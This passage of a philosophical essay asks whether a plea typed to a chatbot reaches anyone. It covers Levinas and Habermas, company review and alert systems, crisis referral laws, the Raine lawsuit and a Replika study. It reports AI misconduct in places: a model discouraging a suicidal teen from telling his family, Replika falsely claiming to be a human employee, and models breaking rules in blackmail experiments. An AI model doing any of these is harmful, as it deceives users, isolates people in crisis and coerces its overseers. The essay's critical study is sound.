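Gunkel is writing about people who read a model's text, whereas in the parent's case a model receives a person's message. If the meaning of a text depends on its recipient, the meaning of the plea would depend on a program, and the parent's intentions as its author would no longer matter. Gunkel presumably wouldn't welcome this result. With Coeckelbergh, he quotes a line that Michel Foucault took from Samuel Beckett, "What does it matter who is speaking?" It matters in a plea because the speaker is the person who needs the bed.

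The idea that readers make the meaning can still help the parent. If the model reads "locks changed" as a question about locksmiths' prices, the parent, now a reader of the model's reply, can write back and correct it. This shows how the two of them arrive at an interpretation, but not whether the model owes the parent a careful one.

### Who benefits from a machine that can be summoned?

The philosopher Niklas Toivakainen criticises both Gunkel and Introna on different grounds. He thinks people already live in an ethical relation to other people and to animals, and that artefacts get their meaning from us. The ambition to give an artefact an ethical face therefore looks to him like a fantasy of avoiding responsibility. He speaks of a "compensatory logic", in which a device makes up for something people have failed to do for one another. His examples include Paro, a robot seal that care homes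 give to lonely residents. Many of these residents have children and grandchildren, who have to live with not looking after their relatives themselves. He is also suspicious of the claim that cleaning robots give families more time together, since a family can clean together and then cook dinner.

His objection is about machines that have a face for us, but it applies more strongly to machines that could be summoned by our faces. A robot with a face would give me one more being to look after, while a robot that could be summoned would relieve me of looking after someone. The landlord, the council and the neighbours could all tell themselves that the family was already talking to somebody. If they believed that the chatbot was responsible, they might feel less need to act.

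This diagnosis doesn't establish whether the belief is true. People might have bad reasons for wanting machines to be answerable, and the machines might be answerable anyway. Also, not every compensation is an evasion. Someone whose relatives are dead isn't using Paro to avoid them, and a parent who writes to a chatbot at midnight may have tried everyone else first. Toivakainen's suspicion applies more to the people who provide the device than to those who turn to it.

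### Habermas's reasons and Levinas's

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar verdict about chatbots without using Levinas. He starts from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who speaks seriously to another person claims that what they say is true, that it is appropriate under norms the two can share, and that they mean it. The listener may challenge any of these claims, and the speaker should be ready to defend them. People can do this because they share a lifeworld, the common background of things, relationships and experiences against which their words make sense.

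Suppose the chatbot writes, "I'm so sorry. He had no right to do that without a court order." This reply appears to make all three claims. Monti argues that a model can't really make them, because its text doesn't come from living in the world, from belonging to a community of equals, or from any feelings of its own. He adds that a model can't question the rules under which it operates. If its developers ban a word, it can't use the word, contest the ban, or revise it. Monti therefore calls chatbots "linguistic machines", which perform well in conversation without being partners in it. He thinks better explanations of their outputs would bring them somewhat closer to being partners, but the exchange still wouldn't be reciprocal.

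Some of these grounds are weaker than others. A model that can look up the café's opening hours has more contact with the world than one that relies on its training text alone. Monti treats it as settled that models have no subjective states, but other researchers leave the question open. His example of the banned word is also too simple. Models can criticize their own instructions well, and they sometimes break those instructions, as in the blackmail experiments. But breaking a rule isn't the same as revising it for reasons that others could accept. A night porter can't rewrite the fire regulations either, but can argue with the manager, resign, or let the family in and accept the consequences.

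Habermas and Levinas would exclude the model for different reasons. Habermas requires two people to recognise each other as capable of taking responsibility and to exchange reasons as equals. For Levinas, the demand comes before any exchange of reasons and runs in one direction. A neighbour who opens the door but can't explain why has still answered the parent adequately. Habermas can count this neighbour as someone who could give reasons later, but those reasons didn't prompt the neighbour to get up.

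The difference would matter if models improved. If a model kept its own memories, moved about in a robot body, and could argue its developers out of a bad rule, much of Monti's case would no longer apply to it. A follower of Levinas would still want to know whether someone else's hunger could trouble it, and skill in debating norms wouldn't settle that. Some would add that only a being with a vulnerable body can be responsible in this sense. But researchers could check Habermas's conditions, at least in part, while Levinas gives them very little to look for, so an engineer who wanted to build an answerable machine would learn more from Monti.

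### A letter that nobody opens

A third position focuses on the writer rather than on whether the model receives the demand. Suppose the parent had pushed a note through a neighbour's letterbox while the neighbour was abroad for a month. The parent would still have turned to someone and admitted to needing help, and this would have been complete when the note dropped onto the mat. By the same reasoning, the saying in a message to a chatbot would be complete when the parent pressed send, whatever was at the other end.

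Levinas gives this position some support, because he describes the saying as exposure, and people can expose themselves without getting a response. He also took up Paul Celan's comparison of a poem to a handshake. Celan compared a poem to a message in a bottle as well, sent in the hope that it might wash up somewhere. The sender's hope is real even though they can't know whether the bottle will wash up.

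The position also helps with a worry about chatbot users raised in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025). The paper argues that dignity depends on how people treat one another as moral agents, and that chatbots lack the capacities for such respect. People tend to treat chatbots as if they had these capacities, and the paper's subtitle calls chatbot use a violation of self-respect. On that view, writing "please" to a machine would be demeaning. But if the saying belongs to the writer, the parent has done nothing undignified. They asked for help for a child in the only place that was open, and any fault lies with whoever left them no better place to ask.

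Critics can reply that asking requires both a speaker and a hearer. The phenomenologist Adolf Reinach, who had studied with Husserl, held that requests, promises and commands need someone to hear them. Austin similarly thought that many speech acts fail without "uptake", meaning that the audience grasps what the speaker is doing. An essay from the Theopolis Institute, a Christian study centre, takes a related view from the social philosopher Eugen Rosenstock-Huessy, for whom speech is an event between at least two people and language is what remains after the speakers have gone. Critics who follow Gunkel could object differently, because he holds that an unread note doesn't yet mean anything.

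Gunkel's objection is the easiest to answer, because the note's meaning belongs to the said, and the third position concerns the saying. Reinach's is harder, because ordinary speech seems to support both sides. The parent can truthfully tell the neighbour a month later, "I wrote to you asking for help," but "I asked you for help" sounds slightly wrong, and the neighbour could fairly answer that they never knew. So it may be best to say that the parent's turning to someone was complete but the request was not. The neighbour did nothing wrong by being abroad. If they had recognised the handwriting and thrown the note away unread, they would have avoided the request, and most people would blame them even though they never learned what it was.

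A message to a chatbot also differs from the note in its addressee. The neighbour exists and could have come home early, but if a model can't be summoned, the message seems to have no addressee of that kind. It is more like a child's letter to Father Christmas. The child writes sincerely and may confide things they have told nobody else, but their sincerity can't make Father Christmas exist. In several countries, however, postal workers open and answer such letters, and a worker who reads that there is no food in the house can hardly ignore it just because the letter was meant for somebody else.

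## Which people can a plea typed to a chatbot reach?

Even if a plea typed to a chatbot can't summon the model, it may summon an employee of the chatbot company who reads users' messages, or a friend, relative, helpline volunteer or judge who learns of it later. The employee is like a postal worker who opens a letter to Father Christmas and, though it was addressed to someone else, can still get food to the house. But nearly all the ways a plea gets to these people start with signs of suicide or violence, and the locked-out parent's message contains neither.

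### Reviewers inside the company

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a small team that read conversations in which users planned to harm others. The team could ban accounts and refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software first flags an account or a conversation. Trained reviewers then read the flagged passage, the messages around it and any pattern over time, and decide whether the user has broken OpenAI's policies or may commit violence. They can dismiss the case or pass it on for a fuller investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

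The reviewers aren't excused from responding just because nobody addressed the words to them. A hotel guest can't ignore a cry through the wall on the grounds that it was meant for someone else. At the Lubianka, Yevgenia was likewise moved by the backs of people who weren't addressing her.

The reviewer's job is a bigger obstacle. As OpenAI describes it, the reviewer mainly asks whether a user is dangerous or has broken a rule, and only indirectly what the user needs. A reviewer who saw the parent's message could correctly dismiss it as low risk, since being locked out violates no policy. The reviewer also assesses the conversation without joining it, so users can appeal a ban but can't correct a misreading as it happens. The reviewer therefore reads a living person's words much as the colleague read the transcript the next morning.

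### Telling someone who knows the user

Other reviewers can alert someone the user knows. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's. If the software and a trained reviewer find possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents, who don't see the conversation.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) extended this to adults, who can name one contact in their settings. The contact has a week to accept. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation with them first. A small team then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in,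 without details of the chat.

Under this arrangement, the plea is read by a reviewer who doesn't know the user, and the contact, who does, is told only that something is wrong. This protects the user's privacy. It may also fit Levinas's ethics better than forwarding the transcript would, because the contact has to call and listen.

But the feature works only for people who set it up beforehand. NPR warned in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that someone already in crisis might find setup difficult. NPR also estimated, from OpenAI's data, that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. That is roughly 6,000 people an hour, far more than a small team could keep up with, so the software selects which conversations a person sees.

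The alerts for teenagers did badly in a recent test. For its Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the children's media charity Common Sense Media had testers discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating openly on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert came. The wider test produced two alerts from 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The assessment warned of false confidence, which is a real danger because a mother who has switched on alerts may take their absence as a sign that her son is fine.

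An alert can also reach the wrong person, such as a parent who is the cause of a teenager's distress. Adults can choose their contact and remove them at any time, but a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's has less choice about who receives the alert.

### A number to ring

Far more often, the chatbot gives the user a telephone number. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and elsewhere to a website of helplines. The referral doesn't include anything the user has written, so they have to call a stranger and explain everything again, which may be more than they can manage.

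Ateev Mehrotra, who co-wrote a study of chatbots' answers to questions about suicide, told Fortune (2025) that chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person", whereas clinicians can in some circumstances detain a patient to keep them safe. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) similarly noted, after the death of a 29-year-old woman, that a human therapist would have had to report the danger she was in.

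A referral still has merit, because the volunteer who answers can ask questions, hear a voice and be summoned, and the caller has chosen to speak to them. But a company can count a referral as help even if nobody calls.

Laws on chatbots have mostly adopted referral as the remedy. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, requires operators of "companion chatbots" to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, which must include referring users who express them to a crisis service. A New York law in force since November 2025 has a similar requirement. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* described the California bill as also requiring notice to parents or authorities in some cases, but the version the governor signed does not. From July 2027, operators must report to the state how many referrals they issued in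 the previous year, but they don't have to find out how many people called the crisis service.

Neither law requires a human to read the message, and neither covers a family with nowhere to sleep. California's law also exempts bots that businesses use only for customer service, so it would probably not cover the letting agency's assistant even if the parent did write about suicide.

A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company answers that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. By its own account, then, its practice of notifying the police is a policy it could change.

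### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed later that year, sets out their allegations.

The complaint alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. According to the complaint, he wrote in one message that he wanted someone to find out what he was planning and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep it from his family and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." If the complaint quotes the exchange fairly, Adam said outright that he wanted his plea to reach a person, and ChatGPT offered itself as that "someone", although it could not come to his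 room or fetch anyone who could.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Yet the last photograph he uploaded allegedly scored 0%. The complaint says that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them to human reviewers, and chose not to. Its account of this monitoring doesn't mention any employee reading the messages. The family learned of the conversations when they searched his devices after his death.

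"It knows that he's suicidal with a plan, and it doesn't do anything," Maria Raine told NBC News, as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Her anger is easy to understand. By her own side's account, the company's computers held 377 warnings, but these couldn't alarm anyone until a person read them, so perhaps nobody who worked there knew that Adam was in danger.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in its court filing, the company said Adam had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. The company also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued he broke the terms of use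 and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, disputes this account and accuses OpenAI of releasing the model despite concerns about its safety.

According to the filing, as reported by Claims Journal (2025), Adam told ChatGPT that people had ignored his repeated cries for help. If he did write this, it shows that a plea can reach people without moving them to act. It also weakens the defence based on referrals, because someone who says his requests for help were ignored needs more than another suggestion to ask for it.

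Both sides quote Adam, who can no longer explain what he meant. The court has a written record but no speaker, which is the situation Levinas feared. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. In an update that December, it said the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. Fuller transcripts may correct a misleading extract, but they can't establish whether Adam would have accepted either side's account of him.

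The case is now one of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which California has brought together in the San Francisco Superior Court because, as Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains, they raise common questions of law and fact. The latest reported step came on 4 August 2026, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No court had decided by then whether OpenAI was liable. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI had asked the public to reserve judgement while the facts emerge.

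Other families have come to read such messages in the same way. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her parents, her therapist or her best friend. Her mother, Laura Reiley, knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but at first attributed this to job hunting. Relatives who read such messages afterwards may be the people who would most have wanted to answer them. They can still act on behalf of others, and the Raines' lawsuit seems to have helped to some extent, since OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts after it.

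### "Where is the human in Replika?"

Replika is a companion chatbot whose website promises that it "cares". Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026), who work in philosophy, human–computer interaction and law, ask in *Missing the human in AI* where the human is in such a system. Each of them used the free version of Replika for about two weeks in September 2023 and kept a journal.

Replika began as a chatbot that Eugenia Kuyda, one of the founders of the company behind it, made from the text messages of a friend who had died. During the study, it told one researcher that it was a human being who worked for the company, and then, when challenged, that it was a digital being with emotions. It told another that the company had no access to users' personal data, which the researcher had no way to check. Users evidently can't rely on the chatbot to tell them whether a person will read their messages.

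Monti and colleagues conclude that users are not talking to a moral subject. A user can argue with Replika about fair terms, but its developers have already set them. Monti and colleagues think this harms users' dignity, because Replika invites people to offer trust and care to something that can't return them. One could reply, as with the note through the letterbox, that there is nothing undignified in offering the trust, but that doesn't excuse a company for selling a product that invites it.

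The developers' presence is easiest to see in the disclaimer shown to new users, because somebody at the company had foreseen that a user might be in crisis. The disclaimer stated that Replika couldn't help anyone in crisis, and the button beneath it read "I'm not in crisis". A user in crisis could continue only by pressing that button.

According to the paper, systems that bring other people back into the conversation are preferable. One example is Wysa, a mental health chatbot that works within fixed rules and offers access to human therapists, though it doesn't always connect users to them in time.

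### Can a rule's author meet the person it affects?

Levinas argues in *Otherwise than Being* that justice is impossible unless the person who administers it is in proximity, and that judging takes more than applying a general rule to cases. Whoever wrote Replika's warning seems to fail this test, as does a designer who decides in March that reviewers will see every message scoring above 90% for self-harm. The designer so far knows the people who will write those messages in November only as a category.

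The decision can still matter a great deal to them. By the complaint's figures, a 50% threshold would have sent reviewers 181 of Adam Raine's messages. Even a 90% threshold would have sent them 23, each a chance for a person to become concerned.

A designer could object that the work is less remote than this suggests, because they may have read hundreds of earlier messages or talked to bereaved families, and may write the rule with one of those people in mind. Legislators are in the same position, and Levinas didn't think laws were unjust because their authors hadn't met everyone the laws would affect. He wanted institutions to remain open to correction by the people they judge. By that standard, the designer meets only a category of people when writing the rule, but has a chance to meet a particular person when the rule fails and that person complains.

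The worst failures produce no complaint. If the filter scores a message too low, reviewers never see it, so nobody learns that it was missed. The deaths of Adam Raine and Sophie Rottenberg became public because their families spoke about them. If a chatbot sends the parent a repair form and their daughter then spends a night in a doorway, the log may still record a successful reply. A designer who takes responsibility for a rule therefore has to look for the people it missed, for instance by having someone read a random sample of unflagged conversations, with the users' permission.

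Designers also choose what the rules are meant to achieve. The Raines' complaint alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" when they discussed suicide. A designer can write such an instruction in advance, and a model can follow it well, whether or not anyone hears the user.

Operators are often closer to the problem. The letting agency may have a set of keys and an employee on call, so one line telling its assistant to ring that employee when a tenant is locked out could help this family more than any crisis banner. But the agency may also be working for the landlord who changed the locks. The plea would then reach someone who could help but has a reason not to, so the assistant should also give the parent the number of a housing charity.

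### What it costs to have people read

Human readers make a conversation less private. Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism, reported that many people were furious when OpenAI disclosed that reviewers might refer threats to the police. Their anger doesn't show that anyone stopped writing. The survey of people with recent mental health problems is more worrying. It found that many choose a chatbot because they are afraid to tell a person, and review would mean that a person might read what they write.

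Suppose 100 people in danger would write to a chatbot if nobody else could read their messages. If the possibility of review stops 20 of them from writing, but leads a friend to call 8 of the other 80, the overall effect could be good or bad, depending on how much the calls help and how much the chatbot would have helped the 20. Both figures are invented, and companies most need to find out how many people the possibility of review stops from writing.

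Letting users choose the reader, as Trusted Contact does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people who are afraid of telling anyone are unlikely to name a contact. Saying nothing about review would keep more of them writing, but it would deceive them about who might read their words. A company can at least tell users before their first message what a reviewer may see, whom the company may tell and what it will never pass on.

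The other objection is that a reviewer is hardly in proximity to anyone. Reviewers see a queue on a screen, already sorted by software, with a target of one hour for each case. Everything Introna feared about screens applies to them. Unlike the helpline volunteer, they also have no way to ask the writer a question.

Still, Levinas denied that proximity was a matter of distance, and a sentence can make a tired reader pause in a way that it can't affect a threshold. The missing question is also a fault in the job's design, which a company could correct by letting a reviewer enter the conversation, say that they are a person, and ask the user whether they want to talk. Some users would close the window at once, and the reviewer would have to let them. Others might answer and tell the reviewer what the software had got wrong.
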